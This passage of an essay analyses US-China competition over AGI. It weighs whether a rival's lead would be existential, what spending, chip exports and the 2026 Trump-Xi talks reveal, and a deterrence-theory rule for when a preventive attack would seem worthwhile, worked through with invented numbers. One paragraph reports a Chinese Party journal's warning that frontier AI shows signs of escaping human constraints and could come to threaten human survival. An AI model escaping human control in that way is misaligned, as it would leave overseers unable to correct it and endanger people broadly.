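A president blamed for such losses would risk an election defeat, while a Chinese leader might fear prison. Trump cannot run again in 2028 because the constitution limits presidents to two terms, but voters could punish his party. Something similar happened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open up, and John F. Kennedy narrowly won the 1960 election for them. In fact, the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. Eisenhower, who had also reached the two-term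 limit, retired to his farm in Pennsylvania. His government had responded to Sputnik by founding NASA and spending more on science education, and did not attack the Soviet launch sites.

### Could the United States survive losing its primacy?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' search for security, have good reasons to think the United States would remain safe from invasion even if China became richer, better armed and more influential. The White House describes the United States as having abundant resources, no rival power in its hemisphere, borders at no risk of invasion, and oceans between it and the other great powers. Fourteen American submarines carry nuclear missiles, and some are always hidden at sea, so an invasion would still be suicidal.

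Britain is one example of such a decline. In 1945 it still ruled the world's largest empire, but its public debt soon reached about two and a half times its annual output, and in 1946 it had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States. India and Pakistan became independent the next year. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the pound until they agreed to leave, and Britain halted its attack within days. Prime Minister Anthony Eden resigned in January 1957, but his party won the next election with a larger majority, and most British people were living better than before the Second World War. Britain had lost its primacy long before, but it had kept its democracy and built its own nuclear weapons.

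Britain's loss of primacy was easier than America's would be. Britain gave way to a friendly democracy that also promised to defend it, whereas the United States would give way to a government it regards as an adversary, with no stronger friend to turn to. Britain's decline also took decades, which gave governments time to adjust, while a lead in AGI might grow within months. But the United States has nearly five times Britain's population, far more land and energy, and a much larger nuclear arsenal than Britain ever had.

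Allies near China have more to lose than the United States itself:

| Loss | For the United States | For American allies and partners in Asia |
|---|---|---|
| AI standards and export markets | Costly | Costly |
| An AI share-price crash | Costly, and could cost the governing party an election | Costly |
| Military superiority in the western Pacific | Costly | Existential for Taiwan's self-rule if China then took the island; costly for Japan and South Korea |
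| Alliances in Asia | Costly | Possibly existential for states that could not defend themselves |
| A reliable American nuclear deterrent | Possibly existential | Possibly existential |
| Human control over a Chinese AI | Possibly existential for the population | Possibly existential for the population |

This complicates American promises, because Taiwan's leaders may see their survival at stake in a contest that an American president regards as damaging but bearable.

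### The case that AGI would threaten the homeland and self-government

Those who expect worse argue that distance would not protect the United States, because an AGI in China could attack American power stations, banks and hospitals with software. China could also attempt to launch drones from inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine used more than 100 drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack bases thousands of kilometres from the front, and damaged bombers there. China could attempt a similar attack with many more drones, guided by AI.

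The Russian state and its missile submarines survived that attack. To disarm the United States, China would have to destroy or disable hundreds of land-based missiles and every submarine at sea, at nearly the same moment. That is an even larger task than disarming China would be for the United States. Outside experts put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025 and the American stockpile at about 3,700. An AGI would have to be much better at finding submarines to threaten America's deterrent than it would to threaten China's land-based missiles.

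China might still force concessions without disarming the United States. If it could repeatedly black out American cities without justifying nuclear retaliation, a president might agree to leave Taiwan undefended or lift trade controls. Finland faced milder pressure from the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It kept its elections and market economy but took care not to offend Moscow. In 1961, a leading presidential candidate withdrew after a threatening Soviet note. The United States would be much harder to intimidate than Finland, which had a long border with the Soviet Union and no nuclear weapons. Finland also regained its freedom of action after the Soviet Union collapsed, so this kind of loss can be temporary.

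China could also use an AGI to spread propaganda. The White House says it wants to protect the country from threats including influence operations and "cultural subversion". If most Americans got their news and advice from a Chinese AGI, Beijing could use it to favour some candidates and hide stories about others. But Americans would have other systems to choose from, and the government could restrict a foreign one. American institutions also depend less than the Communist Party on an official version of history, and students can already read about American war crimes in their school libraries.

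The strongest argument for treating a Chinese AGI as an existential threat depends on China's lead lasting long enough, and growing large enough, for China to defeat America's nuclear forces or the networks that control them. If that began to happen, American leaders would be the first to know, because their own navy would tell them. Until then, they would have good reason to spend heavily, protect their computer networks and reassure their allies, but much less reason to start a war with a country that could destroy their cities in return.

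## Checking claimed stakes against what both governments do

Officials in Beijing and Washington describe the other side's AI as a grave danger, but they risk very little by saying so. A senator who calls the AI race a moral contest faces no consequences if he is wrong. Exaggeration can also help in bargaining, because a rival may leave something alone if it believes a government would fight over it. Spending money, refusing trade and taking risks are harder to fake, and they show how much a government will give up to avoid a loss.

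### How a government acts when it fears for its survival

Four kinds of conduct would suggest that a government saw a rival's AGI as an existential threat:

- **Explicit red lines.** In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. A government equally afraid of AGI would name the step it would not tolerate.
- **Crash spending.** The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, nearly 1 percent of a year's American output at the time, and nobody knew at the start whether the bomb would work.
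- **Refusal to trade key inputs.** During the Cold War the United States sold grain to the Soviet Union but withheld advanced computers. Selling soybeans to a feared rival is normal, but selling it AI chips would be surprising.
- **Military signals.** In October 1962 American nuclear bombers went on their highest alert of the Cold War.

These signs can mislead. A government that feels safely ahead may not start a crash programme, and one that announces a red line also shows its rival where it feels weak. But a government that shows none of these signs probably does not fear for its survival.

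Neither government has publicly drawn a red line around AGI or put forces on alert over a laboratory's progress. Xi's four red lines do not mention AI, and Washington has not named a level of Chinese AI that it would use force to prevent. The main evidence of how much each government thinks is at stake is therefore what it does on spending and trade.

### China spends on using AI and making chips

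Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. Their main policy, "AI Plus", promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government. It continues the approach of a 2017 national AI plan.

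Spending in China fits this description. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so Beijing could add $200 billion, about 11 times Alibaba's annual AI budget, by spending 1 percent of output. It has not announced AGI spending on that scale. Its new $138 billion venture capital fund favours AI, but mainly AI that controls robots and other machines.

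Beijing's crash programme is in semiconductors. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like", and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chinese chipmakers aim to produce five times as many advanced chips within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, which so far only ASML sells, but a version that factories could use is probably years away.

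China's chip programme would help it to build AGI, but the programme is better evidence that Chinese leaders fear dependence on the United States. Fear of AGI did not start the programme, which dates from plans China set out in 2014 to lead the chip industry. China sped it up after the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's chip supply and the Biden administration restricted AI chips in 2022. China also needs chips for phones, cars and missiles.

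China's restraint in buying foreign chips also suggests that its leaders don't expect an American AGI to bring down the Party within two years. Leaders who expected that would want every chip they could get. Washington allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, if they have a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that few had ordered it because China was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, since critics attack the administration for allowing them. Chinese companies had also been renting better chips in other countries, so they may not have needed the H200.

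China dominates the supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, and could also put pressure on American AI by withholding them. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records that in May China promised to address American concerns about shortages of several of these metals. Four months later the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing seems to be using the metals to bargain over trade in general, since it would have little reason to promise more of them if it wanted above all to stop an American AGI.

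### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, he said countries should cooperate openly to encourage innovation, keep AI safe and controllable, respect one another's civilisations, and improve global governance. He also said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo.

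The commentary calls AI a new engine of economic growth and says it should be a "trusted tool" for humanity. It does not mention AGI. It devotes much more space to helping poorer countries, including through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them developing, according to Asia Times (2026).

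The speech is weak evidence that Xi feels calm about AGI. He was speaking to foreign guests he wanted to attract to Chinese technology and Chinese-backed institutions. A country that is behind also gains when everyone shares technology, so a leader terrified of an American AGI might have given the same speech.

### The warning about an intelligence explosion

Four months later, a much more alarming passage appeared on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on 27 November, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

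This danger is existential in the fullest sense, but it threatens the whole population and does not depend on the United States winning. The column says that no country can manage such risks alone. Its complaint about foreign advantage is in a separate passage, which cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of venture investment in AI.

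The column also carries less authority than a speech by Xi, because it is a short online digest of an article published two weeks earlier under the name Qing Yuan. The warning takes up one sentence, after others about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. A companion column published the same day, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, a modest first step against a threat to human survival.

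The passage still matters because editors at a Party journal do not print such an idea carelessly. Officials who want to raise the danger inside the government can now quote a Party source. The passage would mean much more if Xi repeated the warning or the government funded work to address it.

### Specialists disagree about how seriously China takes AGI

Specialists disagreed about such signs before the column appeared. In September, *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) collected the views of a dozen of them. Many people in the AI industry had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and worth an enormous effort to build. Thompson found that they were becoming less certain of this.

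Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries. Sheehan argues that people in the United States interpret every new result as a sign that AGI is approaching, while China's political leaders judge the evidence without assuming that it is. But he also says that AI is now by far the technology those leaders care about most, so their focus on factories does not mean they consider AI unimportant.

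Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most observers believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot say AGI is their goal, and other companies have told investors they hope to build AI that improves itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said much the same in a closed meeting with investors in May, according to a leaked transcript. Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on safety and security.

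Chorzempa and Chan could both be right, because one describes companies and the other mainly policymakers. The government's views matter more here because it would decide whether to risk a war, but company founders can influence it. Xi met Liang and other business leaders in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's success shook American share prices.

Another reason for caution, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, is that each country may fail to recognise what the other is building. Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, whereas many Americans expect software to improve itself very quickly. Each vision suits what the country already has, which is robots and factories in China and powerful chips in the United States. An American analyst who looked only for giant data centres could therefore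 miss a Chinese AGI effort based on robots.

### American chip sales to China

American officials speak more openly about AGI, and some describe losing to China as a catastrophe. Sheehan summarises Bessent's view as "it's all over" if China wins, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. A government that held this view would try to keep every useful AI chip out of China.

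Washington has only partly cut off China's access to advanced AI chips. It has restricted sales since October 2022 and still bans the most advanced chips, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that he would approve licences to sell the H200 to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts".

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision, arguing that the critics' case depends on superintelligence arriving soon and that strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market without stopping China. The essay assumed that AI progress had levelled off, which the advances of 2026 have disproved, but it correctly identifies AGI's timing as the central issue. An H200 sold today will be obsolete long before AGI arrives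 if that is ten years away, but could help China when it matters most if AGI is only a year away.

In late November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling anything better. On the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the administration had issued its rule against renting restricted chips through other countries. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is really using the chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher.

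The new rule was politically risky because it could have spoiled a summit that Trump wanted to go well. But it also followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, so embarrassment may have motivated it as much as fear of Chinese AGI. Members of Congress wanted to go further. The House had already passed a bill to control remote access, and some senators wanted Congress to review licences for chip sales.

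Different parts of the government also disagree. The Commerce Department runs the controls, but its export bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chips, and later played them down. A policy shaped by such disputes may not match any one official's view of the stakes.

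### Money and the September accord

American spending on AI reaches the scale of a crash programme. Four companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, which is about 2 percent of American output and more than twice the Manhattan Project's share. But these private companies expect to make a profit. Their spending reflects what investors believe about AI's value, and would probably be large even if China had no AI industry.

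The government has left those companies in charge. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not just the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence. In December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters.

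Asking companies to hire auditors is a much milder step than the Manhattan Project, which the army ran in secret. It suggests that officials worry about accidents with American AI, but not that they are preparing for a contest the country might not survive. They may also think that private companies will keep the lead without government control, as they have so far.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

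Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became more prominent each time. The accounts from the two governments differ:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The White House summary does not mention AI | The two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
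| Shenzhen, November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

After the Beijing summit, the White House listed 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but left out AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An administration that regarded Chinese AI as the main danger to the country might be expected to list it first. The White House may have left it out because the talks had not yet produced anything, or because it was writing for farmers and manufacturers.

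In September the American and Chinese accounts nearly matched. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both the dialogue and the incident channel. But the White House said that both countries would use the term "super intelligence", while Chinese reports continued to call the technology AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

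*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) is the official Chinese record of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi asked for better communication and coordination on AI safety, but the record puts this last among his remarks, after the general relationship, Taiwan, trade and law enforcement. Trump proposed cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. He also said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

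Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed AI should not be allowed to launch major military operations on its own. The Chinese record has only the broader phrase about human control, so it does not confirm how far Xi committed himself. In 2024, Xi and Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers many more weapons.

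None of these accounts mentions a limit on building AGI, a way to inspect laboratories or a promise not to attack data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open.

The friendly meetings show that neither leader let AI stand in the way of trade deals, but they do not prove that the leaders are unafraid. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both less than a year earlier. Governments also read each other's invitations with suspicion. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

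### Why words and conduct differ

Leaders may not believe that AGI is near, an explanation that fits China better than the United States. Chinese policy concentrates on the uses of existing AI, few Chinese companies have bought the H200, and the clearest warning about an intelligence explosion comes from an online column in Qiushi. A leader who expects AGI in 2040 can sincerely call AI the most important technology in the world and still see no emergency. This explanation may not hold for long, because the Qiushi column and the ambitions of Chinese companies suggest that officials are hearing more about rapid self-improvement than they did a year ago.

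Leaders may instead believe that AGI is coming but care more about other things. Trump wanted farm sales, rare earths and calm relations with Xi. Xi wants China to make its own chips, even if its laboratories must use worse ones in the meantime. If either leader would accept a greater chance of losing the AGI race for these goals, he probably thinks losing would be harmful but not existential, since no president would knowingly trade the country's independence for farm sales.

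A small concession can be reasonable even when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a president thinks that selling H200s would raise the chance of China reaching AGI first from 5 percent to 6 percent, and that China would have a one in ten chance of disarming the United States if it did. The sales would then add a one in a thousand chance of the United States being disarmed. He might accept that if he thought better relations with Beijing would reduce the risk of a war over Taiwan by more. So the chip sales are evidence against extreme fear of a Chinese AGI only to the extent that officials think the chips would help China get there first.

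The third possibility is that leaders are hiding their alarm. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin showed little interest, but he already knew about the atomic bomb from his spies, and within weeks he put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build one. Chinese leaders today would also have reasons to seem calm. Admitting that American AI could topple the Party would encourage its opponents at home and reveal a weakness that Washington could exploit. American leaders might hide their alarm to avoid frightening investors and allies.

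It is hard to rule out that leaders are hiding their alarm, but a large secret AGI programme would be difficult to run. It would need huge numbers of chips, which China lacks, and electricity on a scale that satellites could detect. In the United States, thousands of employees at private companies would know about it. Chinese leaders also state some of their fears publicly. The minister of state security, for example, has warned that foreign AI threatens the Party's control.

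China's leaders most likely take AI very seriously but do not expect an AGI that would decide their fate within the next year or two. Senior American officials talk as if AGI were near, but their government bargains over chips as if a Chinese lead would be a serious setback but not a catastrophe. Both judgements are uncertain because outsiders see little of what leaders discuss in private.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

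Each explanation leads to different expectations about what governments will do next:

| What to watch | If leaders doubt AGI is near | If they care more about other things | If they are hiding alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a dramatic AI breakthrough | Policy changes sharply once they are convinced | Policy changes little | Public policy changes little, but secret spending rises |
| Trade in AI chips | They treat chips much like other goods | They trade chips for gains elsewhere, even when warned that AGI is close | China stockpiles chips through hidden buyers, or Washington quietly delays licences |
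| Leading researchers | They publish as usual | They publish as usual | Some stop publishing or move to secret state laboratories |
| Private briefings | AGI rarely comes up | AGI comes up but ranks below trade or Taiwan | A small group treats AGI as an emergency |

It can be especially revealing when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Silence from American AI companies would be harder to interpret today, because they already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. It would mean more from Chinese laboratories, which still publish detailed papers. American intelligence agencies would have reason to investigate if DeepSeek's best researchers all disappeared from public view at once.

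China's H200 purchases will provide an earlier test. If Chinese companies ignored the chip because they could rent better ones in Malaysia, their orders should rise now that Washington has restricted renting. If orders stay low, Beijing probably puts self-reliance ahead of speed. Secret purchases or new smuggling routes could distort the result, so analysts would also have to track where Nvidia's chips end up.

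The best test on the American side is what Trump would accept in exchange for letting China buy better chips. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle. If he offered Nvidia's newest chips for more rare earths or larger purchases of American farm goods, it would be hard to believe that he expects a Chinese AGI to end American independence. Refusing even a very generous offer would be better evidence that he fears this than any speech.

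## How to turn stakes into an estimate of credibility

A government that stands to lose a great deal from a rival's AGI may still decide not to attack, because the attack could fail or start a war. It has to weigh its stake against the dangers of attacking, which for China and the United States include nuclear war. Since the 1950s, strategists have studied how governments weigh such risks, and their work can be used to estimate roughly when an attack would seem worthwhile.

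### Threats that leave something to chance

Suppose China threatened to launch nuclear missiles unless the United States closed an AI laboratory. Few people in Washington would believe it, because American submarines would destroy China's cities in return. A similar American threat would be just as hard to believe. Cold War strategists faced this problem with the Soviet Union and asked how either superpower could put any pressure on the other.

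The economist Thomas Schelling found a way around the problem by observing that a leader who would never choose nuclear war might still choose a blockade or a limited strike that could escalate into one. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." He compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither will jump, but one can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge, where the ground is loose.

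President Kennedy read a memo by Schelling on this idea in July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, as Gavin recounts in *Book Review Roundtable*. Soviet-bloc forces surrounded the city and could easily have taken it. Schelling advised that any American use of nuclear weapons there should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a general war, and that destroying the targets was incidental. Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a few explosions for the start of an all-out attack and launched everything they had.

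Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, made the idea more precise by defining a state's resolve as the highest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. A state will run more risk if it values winning more or would lose more by giving way, and less if the possible disaster is worse.

Powell also showed that a crisis should not happen when both sides know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute state would have to back down eventually, so it does better to give way before anyone has run a risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. If China had much more to lose than the United States, and both governments knew it, the difference could prevent a confrontation. The danger arises when Beijing thinks its stake is obviously larger and Washington disagrees.

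### Why stakes can matter more than weapons

Robert Jervis (1988) pointed out in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that a government can rationally start a war it expects to lose if it expects not fighting to be even worse. In 1939, Britain and France feared that they would not profit from a war with Germany, but they were still better off fighting than they would have been under Nazi domination. Jervis thought all-out nuclear war was different, because no country would be better off fighting one than making the concessions needed to avoid it.

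In a book published the next year, Jervis argued that the outcomes of disputes between nuclear powers should not closely follow the military balance. Once each side can destroy the other, a larger arsenal adds little, and the side that cares more about the dispute has an advantage. Scholars call this comparison the balance of resolve. Nina Tannenwald, who contributed to the roundtable that Gavin introduced, notes that governments have often acted as if they did not believe the theory. They have kept pursuing missile defences and nuclear superiority, even though the theory implies they were already safe. Leaders who feel insecure despite a working deterrent might also fear a rival's AGI more than the theory implies they should.

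Stakes also help explain some wars between very unequal opponents. France sent up to 400,000 soldiers to Algeria in the 1954–1962 war and destroyed the rebels' network in the capital, but gave up the country within four years of that victory. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) argued that the war was "total" for the rebels, who faced occupation, and "limited" for France, which the rebels could never invade. A country whose survival is not at stake has other uses for its money and young men, and its public eventually turns against the war. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, less than 0.25% of the American population was fighting there as troops. The US government had more soldiers but could not get the political support to send them.

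China resembles Mack's weaker side in one way, because the Party may see its survival at stake while American leaders see only a loss of position. But neither country could occupy the other. Mack's explanation also depends on the stronger side's public tiring of a war over several years, whereas a confrontation over a data centre might last a few days.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, disputes Mack's link between power and stakes. He found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The weaker side also won more often as time went on, which Mack's theory cannot explain, since the gap in power was no smaller in the later wars. Arreguín-Toft thinks how the two sides' military strategies match up predicts the winner better.

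He adds that a strong state may act as if its survival were at stake when it is not. A country that thinks of itself as the leader of the free world may treat the defeat of a distant ally as the end of that role. Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902, partly because it believed its empire depended on the sea route to India. American leaders could come to see the loss of primacy as the end of the country they know. An estimate of resolve should therefore use the loss that leaders believe they face, even if outsiders think it exaggerated.

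### Why a fast change in power can cause a war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how two governments that understand each other's stakes perfectly can still fight when one of them is about to become much stronger.

In a simple example, two states share an income of $100 billion a year. A war would destroy a tenth of it for good and give the remaining $90 billion a year to the winner. Each state has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth an average of $45 billion a year to each. Next year, the rising state's chance of winning will increase to 70 percent. Fighting will then be worth $63 billion a year to it, and it will accept no less in any bargain. That leaves the declining state at most $37 billion a year from then on. If its leaders care enough about the future, they will prefer to fight now for an average of $45 billion.

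Both states would be better off if the rising one promised to keep the old division. But it could break that promise as soon as it was stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides know the promise would then be worthless.

A smaller change would not cause a war in this example. If the rising state's chance of winning increased from 50 to 55 percent, it would demand $49.5 billion a year, leaving the declining state $50.5 billion, more than it could expect from fighting. The break-even point is a change of about 11 percentage points. Below that, the declining state loses less by waiting than the war would destroy.

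If AGI spread gradually through armies and factories, the balance of power might shift too little in any one year to meet Powell's condition, but an AI that rapidly improved itself could shift it fast enough. American leaders might then be unable to reassure Beijing even if they had no wish to harm China, because a later president with far more power could ignore their promises.

### The rule

The calculation needs five quantities, all of them as the leaders considering an attack see them:

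- p is the chance that the rival's AGI causes the loss they fear.
- L is the size of that loss.
- q is the chance that an attack prevents the loss.
- w is the chance that an attack leads to a major war.
- W is the cost of that war.

If the leaders do nothing, their expected loss is pL, the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. For example, a one in five chance of losing 100 points is an expected loss of 20 points.

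If the leaders attack, there is a chance w of a war with a loss of W. Assume that W replaces the other losses, since a government whose cities have been destroyed would not also count the export markets that a rival's AGI might have taken. If no war follows, the attack still has a 1 − q chance of failing, which would leave the leaders with the original expected loss, pL. The expected loss from attacking is therefore wW + (1 − w)(1 − q)pL.

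Attacking pays when this total is smaller than pL, which happens when:

**p > wW / (L[1 − (1 − w)(1 − q)])**

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the original danger goes away, either because the attack works or because a war makes it irrelevant. Under this rule, attacking becomes more attractive as the feared loss grows, and less attractive as war becomes more likely or more destructive.

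### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A major war does 100 points of harm (W = 100), and an attack has a 10 percent chance of starting one (w = 0.1) and a 40 percent chance of preventing the loss (q = 0.4). The expression in brackets is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.46.

If Chinese leaders expect an American AGI to end the Party's rule, they stand to lose everything they care about, as they might in a major war, so their L is also 100. If American leaders expect a Chinese AGI to end their country's primacy but leave it safe, their L might be 30. Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe a similar American loss in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, arguing that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

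Attacking is the better choice for China when p is above 10 / 46, or about 0.22, and for the United States when p is above 10 / 13.8, or about 0.72. Chinese leaders would therefore attack if they saw a one in four chance of the loss, while American leaders would need to think their loss much more likely than not.

The leaders can also ask how much risk of war they should accept. If p is 0.2 for both countries, the highest risk worth running is about 9 percent for China and 2.5 percent for the United States. These figures are close to what Powell means by resolve, although he defines it specifically by the risk of a nuclear strike.

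Now suppose that American leaders come to believe that a Chinese AGI could disarm their nuclear forces or take control of their government, and raise their L to 100. Their threshold falls to 0.22 and their acceptable risk of war rises to 9 percent, the same as China's. The two countries differed only because the example assumed that China's loss was existential and America's was not.

Other assumptions matter as much. Each threshold below comes from changing one number and keeping the rest fixed, and "never" means that an attack would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain.

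| Assumption | Threshold for China (L = 100) | Threshold for the United States (L = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| The losses from AGI are added to those from war | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| The chance of war is 20 percent | 0.38 | Never |
| The attack has a 10 percent chance of working | 0.53 | Never |
| War is ten times as costly | Never | Never |

The estimate depends little on the assumption that the loss from war includes the other losses, but it depends enormously on how bad a leader thinks war would be. A Chinese leader who cares only about staying in power might consider being overthrown as bad as losing a nuclear war. One who also cares about the lives of his people would consider the war far worse, and would not attack even if he were certain that the Party would otherwise fall.

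The chance that an attack works, q, is also easy to overestimate. If the attacker cannot make good use of the delay, q is close to zero, however much damage the attack does.

### Estimating the chance of the loss

The probability p combines several beliefs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that America's adversaries might be uncertain whether AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. Suppose Chinese leaders put the first at 50 percent, the second at 80 percent if the first is true, and the third at 50 percent if both are true. Multiplying these gives a p of 0.2, just below China's threshold in the example.

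An estimate should pair each possible loss with its own probability. Chinese leaders may think it quite likely that an American AGI would reduce their country's exports somewhat, and very unlikely that it would end Party rule. Combining the probability of losing exports with the severity of losing Party rule would make an attack look far more attractive than it is.

Leaders who fear several outcomes can add up the expected loss from each. In the example, attacking makes sense for either country when the total is above about 22 points. If Chinese leaders see a 5 percent chance of losing power, worth 100 points, and a 60 percent chance of an economic setback, worth 10, their total is 11, about half the level at which an attack would make sense.

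### From the attacker's choice to the target's belief

The rule estimates when an attack would seem worthwhile to the attacker, but credibility depends on what the target believes about that calculation. American officials cannot know how Chinese leaders would weigh an attack, so they have to consider several ways they might do so.

Suppose the officials are fairly sure that Chinese leaders put p at 0.3. They think there is a 40 percent chance that these leaders expect to lose power, with an L of 100, and a 60 percent chance that they expect only a serious setback, with an L of 30. Leaders who expect to lose power would attack, because 0.3 is above their threshold of 0.22, but leaders who expect only a setback would not, because their threshold is 0.72. A Chinese threat would then have a credibility of 40 percent. What the leaders spend and refuse to trade should move this figure. A speech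 about survival should barely move it, because leaders who expect only a setback also gain from making one.

A leader may not carry out even a sincere threat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observed that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds "when the chips were down". A leader who accepted a 9 percent chance of war in a planning meeting might reject it on the day of the attack. American officials in the example might therefore put the credibility of the threat somewhat below 40 percent.

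### What the rule leaves out

The formula does not account for the target's choices about whether to retaliate and whether to rebuild. An American government that valued its AI programme highly would probably do both, which would raise w and lower q.

The target may also refuse to give way to a threat it fully believes. Suppose the United States would lose 50 points by closing its leading AI projects, again an invented figure. If it carried on and China attacked, there would be a 10 percent chance of a war in which it lost 100 points, and otherwise a 40 percent chance of losing the projects anyway. The expected loss is 10 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 50, or 28 points. Since that is less than 50, the United States would do better to carry on even if it were certain China would attack.

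Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that in the 1960s the United States underestimated how much North Vietnam valued reunification. American officials worked hard to make their threats believable. Walt Rostow, an adviser to the president, thought the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh would give way because he now had factories to protect. But the North was willing to fight the war the Americans were threatening rather than give up on reunification.

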